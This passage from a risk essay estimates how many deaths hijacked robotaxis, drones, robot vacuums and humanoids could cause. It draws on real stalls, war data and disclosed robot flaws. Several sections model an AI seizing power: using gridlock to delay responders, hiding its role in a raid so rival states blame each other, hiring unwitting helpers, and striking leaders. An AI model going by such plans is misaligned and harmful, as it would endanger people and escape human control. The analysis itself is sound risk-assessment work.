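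The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

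San Francisco was far from percolation. Even if all 829 cars had stopped at once, they would have reached the Manhattan threshold on only about 64 km of traffic lane. The emergency services had trouble anyway, which suggests that densities below the threshold are less safe than the street maps imply. It is hard to tell how much of the trouble the taxis caused, because the traffic lights that lost power would have jammed the streets without them, and Waymo names the power cut as the main cause.

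A stall in Wuhan, in central China, is easier to interpret because the city's power was on. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stopped, some in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (AP, 2026). Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

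数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number of stalled cars at 80 to 100 and describes heavy congestion and several rear-end collisions. It attributes the stall to a safety rule in the cars' software that stopped them on the spot when they lost contact with the company's cloud servers. However, Baidu had not published the exact cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

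If the Chinese account is right, an attacker could stop a fleet by cutting its connection, without controlling the steering. Stopping is sensible when one car has a problem, but bad when a hundred cars do it at once. A Chinese national standard, which was awaiting approval in the summer of 2026, would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection themselves instead of relying on remote staff.

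The fleet took far longer to recover than the roads did. According to FintecDaily, Baidu's taxis returned to Wuhan only in August, about four months after the stall, and then mainly in the suburbs. China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars a few weeks after the stall. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations were in force again. An attacker who wanted to block streets would have blocked a few places for a couple of hours, and the authorities would then have taken the whole fleet off the road.

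San Francisco's stall still appears to be the largest by number of cars. The city had a minor one later, in November 2026, when several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### How much time gridlock could buy

Disruption takes far fewer machines than mass killing. At the Manhattan threshold, disrupting a city with 2,000 km of traffic lanes would take 26,000 stopped cars, and a hundred such cities would take 2.6 million. Killing 820 million people with cars on ordinary streets would take about a billion, several hundred times as many. The comparison is rough because other cities have different street plans, but the difference is large enough that even a big error would not reverse it.

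Few people would die of the gridlock itself. In a city of eight million, roughly 175 people die on an ordinary day. If closed roads doubled that for three days, about 500 more people would die, a sixth of the 3,000 deaths estimated for a mass car hack. Worldwide, about 60 million people die each year, so if gridlock everywhere doubled the death rate, it would have to last nearly 14 years to kill 820 million. These estimates leave out hunger, which would cause most of the deaths if food lorries could not move for weeks. But people would have cleared the main roads long before then unless something else stopped them.

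Gridlock therefore matters mostly as a first attack that slows the response to another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises a similar worry that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way during a natural disaster. Police, soldiers and engineers driving to a power station or a laboratory would arrive late, probably by hours in most places and days in the worst. Helicopters and people already on site would not be delayed.

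But gridlock also reveals that an attack is under way, because everyone would notice tens of thousands of cars stopping at once. That would undermine an attack that has to go unnoticed for a week, such as the quiet release of a disease. Gridlock helps most when the attacker has a second attack ready that takes only hours and that people would otherwise arrive in time to stop.

### Blocking roads or attacking along them

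Seized cars also need open roads to run people over, so an attacker who has filled the streets with stopped cars can't send other cars down them.

The conflict begins well below the threshold. On a two-lane road with 6 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, a car has a 36 per cent chance of getting through one kilometre and a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through five. On a three-lane road, the chance of getting through five kilometres is 43 per cent. A car could turn off to find another route, since most of Manhattan's network is still connected at this density, but it would lose speed and give people time to get indoors. Once the network has broken up, each car can reach only the people on streets still connected to its own.

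Wrecks block roads too, and an attack meant to kill could produce enough of them to gridlock a city. In the scenario behind the 3,000-death estimate, 64 per cent of the vulnerable cars on the road end up crashing. If every car in Manhattan were vulnerable, that crash rate would wreck about twice the share of cars needed to break up the street network in medium traffic. The gridlock would make it much harder to keep up the daily death toll for months, as a global catastrophe by car would require.

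The attacker can partly avoid this by attacking first and blocking roads afterwards, or by blocking some districts and attacking in others. Both plans reduce the harm, because emergency services can still move during the first attacks, and cars blocking roads in one district can't be used to attack people in another.

Cars also use up their charge while stuck in gridlock. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, ordinary holiday traffic in San Francisco trapped dozens of Waymos near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, adds that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Nobody could have driven them without charging them first.

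## Drone warfare and what civilian drones lack

Drones can fly over the wrecks and traffic jams that would stop a hijacked car, and the war in Ukraine shows that small drones can kill in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry counted about 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by its drones between January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). If about a third of them died, drones killed roughly 100,000 people in ten months, which is far more than local mass-casualty damage. But these drones had an army's support, which a hijacked delivery or camera drone would lack.

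### Drones per casualty

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Ukraine's General Staff counted 449,000 drone missions in July 2026, of which 376,000 were FPV missions (Чиренко, 2026, *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць*). The defence ministry counted 30,272 soldiers killed or wounded that month. That is about 12 FPV missions, or 15 drone missions of all kinds, for each casualty.

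Figures for Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, its military's drone branch, give a slightly better rate. In October they flew about 151,500 strike missions and reported 16,796 Russian casualties, or about 9 missions per casualty, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua. *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026) gives round numbers of 25,000 drones and 2,000 casualties a day, or 12.5 drones per casualty.

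The formula D = N × a × k uses deaths rather than casualties. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026), the Unmanned Systems Forces hit 801 soldiers on 8 November, a record for one day, and reported that 281 of them (35 per cent) were killed and 520 wounded.

| Source of the figures | Strike missions or drones | Casualties | Missions per casualty | Missions per death |
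|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Ukrainian forces, July 2026 | 376,000 | 30,272 | 12 | 35 |
| Unmanned Systems Forces, October 2026 | 151,500 | 16,796 | 9 | 26 |
| Axe's daily figures | 25,000 | 2,000 | 12.5 | 36 |

So k is between about 0.03 and 0.04. This estimate is rough because one record day may not be typical, some of the wounded die later, and a drone that returns can fly more than one mission. The mission and casualty counts also come from Ukraine, which has an interest in impressive results, although the defence ministry says that video documents every strike in its count. Even an error of a factor of two in k would not change the conclusions about global catastrophe.

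A larger correction is needed because most of the hits were on things such as vehicles and equipment, not people. Ukrainian drones hit 226,000 targets in July, so at most about one hit in seven was on a person, unless single hits often struck several people. If every hit had struck a person and 35 per cent of the victims had died, k would have been about 0.18. That figure is a better guide to what an attacker with armed drones could do if they wanted only to kill people.

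Officials give drones a larger share of the fighting than the casualty figures suggest. In June 2026, РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) put the drones' share of Russian losses at more than 90 per cent. In September the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones made 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The ministry's video count recorded 27,829 casualties in the first 25 days of October, a rate of about 34,500 for the full month. The General Staff put total Russian losses that month at 49,040, so on these figures drones caused about 70 per cent. Cameras miss some casualties and the General Staff's total is an estimate, so the true share could lie anywhere between that figure and the officials' figures.

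Drones are also inflicting casualties at a rising rate. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported inflicting 13,468 casualties in September and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Russia flies drones on a similar scale. It used 8,836 attack drones in 24 hours at the start of December and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola's *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026).

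### Explosives, crews and supplies

Nearly all killing by drones in war depends on explosives. A camera drone is light and has plastic rotors, so it can injure someone by flying into them but will rarely kill. There is no good figure for k here, but if one hijacked drone in a thousand killed someone, ten million drones would kill 10,000 people, and a global catastrophe would take 820 billion drones. A delivery drone can carry more, but a remote attacker can't load it with explosives by breaking into its software.

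Crews matter too, and counting only attacks understates how many there are. Of the 255,600 missions that the Unmanned Systems Forces flew in October, about 104,000 were for reconnaissance, or two for every three strikes. Russia also depends on reconnaissance. A small copter drone that spots a target can lead to a full attack, and Ukraine shot down a record 24,000 of these copters in August (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*).

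An AI could take over this part of the work most easily. It wouldn't need thousands of trained pilots, and it could compare the pictures from a whole city's drones at once. Hijacked camera drones would also already have the cameras they needed. Seized drones would therefore be much better at watching people than at killing them. They could help an attacker that already had weapons nearby, but without those weapons, watching the streets wouldn't kill anyone.

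The pace of the war depends on supplies. Most attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so 376,000 FPV missions in a month require factories to build about 12,000 new drones a day, and lorries and soldiers to bring them to the front. Ground robots now carry some of the supplies. They completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). In June Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander, said that such robots handled a significant part of front-line logistics (Радіо Свобода, *Сирський оцінив перевагу Сил оборони над Росією за напрямком FPV-дронів*). This weakens the argument that drones will always need people to supply them, but the robots still depend on an organisation that builds, loads and repairs them.

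No one would replace the drones a hijacked fleet lost. A million seized drones would be enough for less than three months of FPV missions at Ukraine's rate. Even if they all carried explosives and were as effective as Ukraine's, they would kill between 28,000 and 39,000 people before they were used up. Without explosives, most of them would survive the first flight, but they would have to land and recharge within an hour.

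Civilians might be easier to kill than soldiers, who expect drones, spread out, hide and jam radio signals. A crowd at a market does none of this, so k could be far higher in the first minutes of a surprise attack with armed drones than it ever is at the front. Soldiers keep coming within reach of drones because their commanders send them forward, but civilians can go indoors, as they would to escape hijacked cars. Drones that work well against people in the open are much less effective against people inside buildings.

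### A raid on bombers

Small drones can do damage disproportionate to their number when they hit valuable targets. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, in what it called Operation Spiderweb. It had hidden the drones and their explosives in lorries, which drivers parked near the bases. By most accounts the drivers didn't know what they were carrying. President Zelensky said the raid used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than 18 months to prepare.

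The number of aircraft hit is disputed. The SBU claimed 41. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, and analysts who studied satellite photographs counted roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. The counts differ partly because some include damaged planes, which may fly again. By the American figures, the attack used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed.

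Russia reported no deaths, but the raid mattered because Russia has a limited number of long-range bombers and stopped making the older types decades ago.

Those bombers can also carry nuclear weapons, so an attack on them by a hundred drones might contribute to a global catastrophe. If a nuclear power believed that a rival was destroying its nuclear weapons, it might use them while it still could. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, make wars more likely to start or escalate, including nuclear wars. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also examine the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons, separately from drone swarms, in a book chapter on global catastrophic risk. After Spiderweb, Russia continued its attacks with conventional missiles and drones and did not use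 nuclear weapons. This single case is weak evidence that a country would show restraint after another such raid, especially as Russia knew who had attacked it and why. An AI might hide its part in a raid and let two governments blame each other.

Such an attack would still need explosives near the target. A hijacked camera drone could fly over an air base and alarm the guards, but it could not do the damage the SBU's drones did.

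### Exploding pagers and radios

The pager attack in Lebanon relied even more on preparation. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Lebanon's health minister put the toll for both days at 37 dead and 2,931 injured; later counts are about 40 dead and more than 3,400 injured. The dead included at least two children. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

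Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, and the Washington Post traced the first of the doctored radios to 2015. Some early commentators thought that hackers had made the batteries overheat, and people sometimes cite the attack as proof that ordinary electronics can become bombs. Hacking a normal pager or phone gives an attacker control over its software, but the device contains nothing that could cause explosions like those in Lebanon.

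About one in 80 of the attack's victims died, although the bombs were on their bodies or in their hands. The pagers alone killed 12 people on the first day. Hezbollah had reportedly ordered about 5,000 of them, so there was roughly one death for every 400 pagers, a k of 0.0025. This is lower than the k for armed drones in Ukraine.

For Hezbollah, the injuries were worse than the deaths. A source close to the group told Reuters that 1,500 fighters could no longer serve, many because they had lost their eyesight or hands. The group also lost trust in its own equipment. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, called the attack an unprecedented blow in a speech eight days before an Israeli air strike killed him. Israel then killed more of Hezbollah's leaders and invaded southern Lebanon.

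This is close to a real example of an opening strike. The devices injured fighters and disrupted communications, but aircraft and soldiers did most of the later damage. Even then, Hezbollah survived, though badly weakened. It chose a new leader about a month after Nasrallah's death and kept firing rockets until a ceasefire in late November.

### Can a few strikes win control?

An AI seeking power might find it more useful to copy these raids than to attack civilians in large numbers. It could target a few hundred people or sites and leave the rest of the population alone.

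Governments can replace leaders who are killed, because presidents have deputies and ministries have officials who know the work. Killing several layers of leadership at once could cause days or weeks of confusion, which might be enough for an AI to take power if it already controlled the army's communications or had human allies ready to take office. Otherwise, the country would be angry, and its new leaders would start looking for whoever was responsible.

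Equipment can be harder to replace than officials. Spiderweb targeted aircraft that Russia couldn't rebuild quickly, and an AI could likewise look for the few machines or sites that the defence against it depended on. This is a stronger reason to take hijacked machines seriously than stories of mass killing are. But both raids took a long time to prepare and depended on people who bought, built, carried and hid things. Seizing a fleet wouldn't provide the preparation or the people. It could reveal where a target is and when it moves, which might be more useful to an attacker than the machines themselves.

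### Turchin's assessment of killer drones

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, apparently written in early 2018 by the extinction-risk researcher Alexey Turchin, is the most direct attempt to calculate whether drones could kill everyone. Turchin was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a fictional 2017 film in which palm-sized drones recognise chosen people and kill them. The film was made by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Turchin asked what would have to be true for such drones to threaten humanity as a whole.

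Turchin started with a deliberately simple model in which each drone destroys itself and kills at most one person. Killing everyone would then take about 10 billion drones, the world's population rounded up. The cheapest camera drones cost about $30 at the time, so 10 billion would have cost $300 billion without weapons or delivery, which he considered too much even for a superpower. They could also fly only a kilometre or two. He concluded that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk and asked what might change over the following ten years.

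His main answer is price. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone. He thought mass production could bring the price down to that, and perhaps even to $1. Delivery is harder, because a billion drones of 100 grams each weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could carry.

Turchin turned the usual objections into conditions, and he thought that drone swarms could be a global risk only if these held:

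- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- AI good enough to guide them arrives and becomes small several years before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- They can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps with larger drones to carry them.
- They outnumber their targets, and defences lag behind.
- Somebody builds huge numbers of them, and an arms race, a war, a hack or a mistaken order turns them on civilians.

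The second condition is odd in an AI takeover scenario. Turchin meant that a superintelligence would have better weapons, so drones would matter most before one exists. But he also described a "young" AI that lacks the time to invent its own weapons and so takes over existing military robots. He argued that such an AI would not have to be very clever to do harm, because once a robot army exists, the remaining instructions are simple. He also listed self-driving cars, home robots and civilian drones among the things hackers might seize, but did not estimate how many people they could kill.

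He considered a wide range of defences and found a drawback in each.

| Defence | Advantage | Drawback, according to Turchin |
|---|---|---|
| Other drones | Good at finding attackers | Defenders need more drones than the attacker |
| Lasers | Work at a distance and can fire many times | Expensive, and need a clear line of sight |
| Gun turrets | A tested way to stop aircraft | Expensive, with a short range |
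| Nets and fences | People can make them locally | May fail under repeated attack |
| Radio jamming | Stops drones from coordinating | Large equipment with a short range |
| Bunkers | Protect against attack from the air | Need outside air, and other weapons may hit them |
| Submarines and remote islands | Very hard for drones to reach | Shelter only a few people |

Evidence from Ukraine supports part of this pessimism. Defenders there stopped 4,859 of the 6,473 long-range attack drones that Russia launched in October 2026, or 75 per cent, according to 24 Канал's *Знешкодили майже 5 тисяч безпілотників* (2026). They did less well against small drones, disabling more than 43,000 short-range military ones that month, according to УНН's *Сили оборони України за жовтень знищили понад 8 тисяч повітряних цілей* (2026). That is only about a sixth of the month's total if Russia was flying about 9,000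 attack drones a day, as it did in early December. But a drone that nobody shoots down can still miss, crash or find no target, which is one reason it takes so many to cause one casualty.

Turchin estimated the chance that drone swarms alone would cause human extinction at about 1 per cent, but gave no calculation. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

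### Testing the numbers

In Turchin's simple model, a and k are both 1, so every drone reaches a person and kills them. The war in Ukraine provides evidence about k that he didn't have. The table shows how many armed drones would have to attack to kill 820 million people, and what they would cost at $10 each, the price he hoped for.

| Basis for k | Deaths per drone (k) | Drones needed | Cost at $10 each |
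|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's simple model | 1 | 820 million | $8 billion |
| Ukraine, if every hit had been on a person | 0.18 | 4.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Unmanned Systems Forces, October 2026 | 0.039 | 21 billion | $210 billion |
| All Ukrainian forces, July 2026 | 0.028 | 29 billion | $290 billion |

The first two rows are more worrying than Turchin's conclusion. He asked about killing everyone, but a global catastrophe needs only a tenth as many deaths, and at his hoped-for price even the second row is well within the budget of a large state. But FPV drones in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars, and at $300 each the second row comes to about $1.4 trillion. An attacker would also have to move 460,000 tonnes of drones close to billions of people without being stopped.

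Ukraine's drones killed about 10,600 soldiers in July, if 35 per cent of the casualties they caused were deaths. At that rate, they would take about 6,400 years to kill 820 million people.

Hijacking military drones instead of civilian ones would get around the lack of explosives, but there are far too few of them to cause a global catastrophe. The General Staff put the ratio of Ukrainian to Russian FPV use in July at 1.6 to 1, so the two armies together flew about 610,000 missions that month. If an attacker captured enough armed drones for all of those missions and each drone killed one person, it would be a national disaster, but the death toll would be less than a thousandth of a global catastrophe's.

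The formula gives a much smaller number for civilian drones. Turchin cited a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021. Even if an attacker seized that many, got them all into the air near people and killed one person per drone, the 67 million deaths would be about a twelfth of the threshold. At one death per thousand drones, the toll would be 67,000. The real figure would be lower still, since many drones are stored with empty batteries.

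### An AI with helpers or factories

This assumes the AI has only what it can seize. An AI with human helpers could get them to fit explosives to drones, and they wouldn't have to know whom they were working for. Spiderweb's drivers apparently thought they were moving ordinary cargo, and an AI that can write convincing messages and pay invoices could probably hire people for similar jobs. A few dozen helpers might be enough for a raid on chosen targets.

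Hijacked civilian drones would not be enough for mass killing. Billions of armed drones would require factories, a supply of explosives on the scale of a major war, and an equally large transport system. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* calls some autonomous weapons "scalable weapons of mass destruction". That description is fair if somebody has already built them in large numbers, because a small group could launch as many as it owned without needing a pilot for each one.

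Maas and colleagues also consider the barriers to using such swarms and why states may not want to. An AI might not share those reasons, since it could run a factory without a state's concerns about cost, public opinion or retaliation against its citizens. The lack of such arsenals today is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would build if it could.

But an AI with that much industry would be making purpose-built machines. Hijacked drones might help it earlier on, by watching police stations or carrying small parts between workshops. To build up that industry, it would have to buy explosives and run factories while people were still in charge, and inspectors, suppliers and neighbours would all have a chance to notice.

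## Robot flaws found in 2026 and the effect of larger fleets

People can escape hijacked cars and most drones by going indoors. Robots that vacuum floors, carry parts or greet customers are already indoors, often within arm's length of someone who trusts them. In the summer of 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in two such robots. One flaw let a nearby attacker take control of a humanoid robot that could injure someone. The other could have given an attacker control of hundreds of thousands of robot vacuum cleaners, though these can hardly hurt anyone.

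### A humanoid hacked from across the room

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall that weighs about 35 kg. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) puts its price at $20,000. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes how he took full control of the research version of the G1 from Bluetooth range without a password. The attack gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme called the attack "wormable", meaning that a hacked robot could pass it on to another in range, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

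Like a disease, a worm keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Humanoid robots are still so rare that most outbreaks would have ended in the building where they began. The exceptions would be outbreaks in places that keep many robots together, such as laboratories and rental companies. A rented robot could carry the infection to another city.

Unitree has fixed at least part of the problem. The attack relied on a Unitree cloud service that did not check whether the account making a request owned the robot, and the company added that check in July. A day after Laflamme's write-up, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported finding no Unitree guidance that confirmed a fixed version of the robot's own software. Unitree released a new version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme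 has not tested it.

Other flaws in Unitree's robots had a longer range or affected more models. In a December 2025 talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, researchers described a cloud flaw that let them take over any internet-connected G1. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in two of the company's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in how Unitree protects software updates, which appeared to affect everything the company was selling in February 2026.

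So the number of G1s in existence, rather than Bluetooth range, ultimately limits an attack on them. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly G1s, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). If an attacker seized 7,000 of these robots and each killed one person, the death toll would be near the top of the range for local mass-casualty damage.

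### Vacuum cleaners with a shared weakness

Each Shark robot vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service. A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that one vacuum's certificate would let an attacker command any Shark device in the same region of Amazon's cloud, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. He bought two vacuums and used the first one's certificate to take control of the second. On models with the right hardware, an attacker could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

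Next, tokay0 monitored one cloud region for a full day and logged the serial numbers of about 1.52 million Shark machines. About 674,000 of them (44 per cent) sent back a reply linked to the command feature. He took this as evidence that those machines could receive such commands, according to Vacuum Wars, but he had tested the attack only on hardware he owned. The 674,000 figure is therefore an estimate of how many machines in that region an attacker could have reached.

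Tom's Hardware reports that tokay0 told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the company closed it on 20 July. Somebody else could have found and used the flaw in those 20 weeks, though there is no public evidence that criminals did. SharkNinja protected every vacuum at once by changing its cloud service, so owners didn't have to install anything. A central service that gives an attacker reach across a fleet also lets the maker repair the whole fleet in a day, provided that the maker still controls the service.

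The vacuums could not have killed many people. One might trip somebody at the top of the stairs, and if one in every 10,000 did so fatally, 674,000 vacuums would cause 67 deaths. To cause a global catastrophe, each would have to kill about 1,200 people. Like hijacked camera drones, they would be more useful for watching people, because their cameras and maps show the inside of a home and who is in it.

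One person can reach many robots with very little effort. IAPP describes an engineer who wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum with a video game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Because of a flaw in those servers, his own vacuum's credential also gave him data from about 7,000 others in more than 20 countries.

Such weaknesses are common. On 2 December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could use 167 over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. The group found confirmed fixes for half of the 255, compared with 90 per cent of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety, but it was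 not counting actual attacks. The figures count flaws rather than machines, so they don't measure how many robots one attacker could seize.

### How well AI controls a robot body

An attacker who hacks into a humanoid robot still has to control what it does. Until recently, this required a skilled operator or software trained for one kind of robot, which would have made it hard to use thousands of robots at once. General-purpose AI models can now do part of this work.

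*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. It got five practice attempts per task, carried over only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

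The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Every model tested walked the robot to its destination every time, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a success rate of 96 per cent. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Laboratory results were more uneven. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in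 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

Robot control has improved very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control system by its odds of beating a fixed older one. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But if the recent pace held for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading test with real robots, so it would be unwise to base long-term reassurance on robots' current limits.

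None of these tests measures violence against someone who resists. Unlike a dish, a person can run away, shut a door or push back. A model that drops a dish can usually try again, but a person who has escaped once will be harder to catch. The tests also don't show whether a humanoid stays upright when somebody shoves it, or how it would find people who are hiding.

Slow planning could also limit an attacker. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which one set of tasks took an average of 32.5 minutes and about 17 planning decisions, or about one every two minutes. Without feedback on how its movements had gone, the system needed 58 minutes. All the models did worse when the camera picture was noisy or partly covered, which suggests that covering a robot's cameras, for example with a towel, might be a good defence. An attacker could avoid some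 of the delay by leaving fast movements to a smaller model on the robot, as DeepMind did in the factory trial, where one model kept track of the work and another moved the arms and hands.

A robot that fails at housework could still be dangerous, because hitting someone takes less dexterity than doing laundry. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) describes a demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025 in which security researchers made a hijacked G1 humanoid hit a mannequin on the head. The demonstration shows that a hijacked humanoid can hit a stationary target. There seems to be no public test of whether a humanoid can overpower a healthy adult who fights back, so any figure for the lethality (k) of humanoids is a guess.

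### How many people each humanoid would have to kill

Even with a very high k, there are far too few humanoids in 2026 for hijacked ones to cause a global catastrophe. Companies installed 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025). DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 as more than 38,000. The total is about 54,000, excluding the small number from earlier years. Fewer are probably in use, because some will have broken down or be in storage.

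Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) found just over 22,000 shipments worldwide. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports another firm's count of 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a still higher figure from another Chinese industry body. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in all of 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). If the highest count is right and the counts for other periods are too low by the same proportion, there are about 100,000 humanoids.

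The table assumes that an attacker seizes every robot in the row and that all of them can act.

| Humanoids seized | Where the number comes from | Deaths needed per robot for a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Unitree's shipments in the first half of 2026 | 117,000 |
| 54,000 | Counterpoint's count since the start of 2025 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | The same count, raised to match the highest Chinese figure | 8,200 |
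| 446,000 | A forecast of China's shipments in 2030 alone | 1,800 |
| 1 billion | About one robot for every two households in the world | 0.8 |

The disagreement over today's numbers makes no difference to the conclusion. A humanoid can't kill 15,000 people, and it can't kill 8,200 either.

The gap between the last two rows is large, but exponential growth could close it within a couple of decades. Since China ships nearly all the world's humanoids, the 2030 forecast from Morgan Stanley, cited by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), implies that shipments will grow from about 50,000 a year in 2026 to about 446,000 in 2030, or 73 per cent a year. If that growth continued, the total shipped would pass a billion in about 2043. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, and if they kept quadrupling every year, the total would pass a billion in 2033. Neither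 date is a forecast, because growth rates like these rarely last and most households may not want a humanoid. But building a billion robots is conceivable, since the world's car factories build roughly 90 million vehicles a year and would take about 11 years to build a billion.

### One robot for every two households

Suppose, then, that there are a billion home robots strong enough to do housework. An attacker seizes all of them, half are charged and close enough to somebody to act, and each of those kills one person:

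**D = 1,000,000,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 500 million**

That is about 60 per cent of the threshold for a global catastrophe and more than 60 times the eight million deaths from ten million self-driving cars. If each of the world's roughly two billion households had a robot, the same assumptions would give a billion deaths, which exceeds the threshold. Stories about servant robots that turn on their owners usually assume that robots are this common.

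Home robots could do much more damage than cars because they work among the people they would attack. Most cars are parked at any moment, and people can escape the rest by going upstairs. A home robot can probably open doors and may be in the room while people sleep, so the usual advice to go indoors would be useless.

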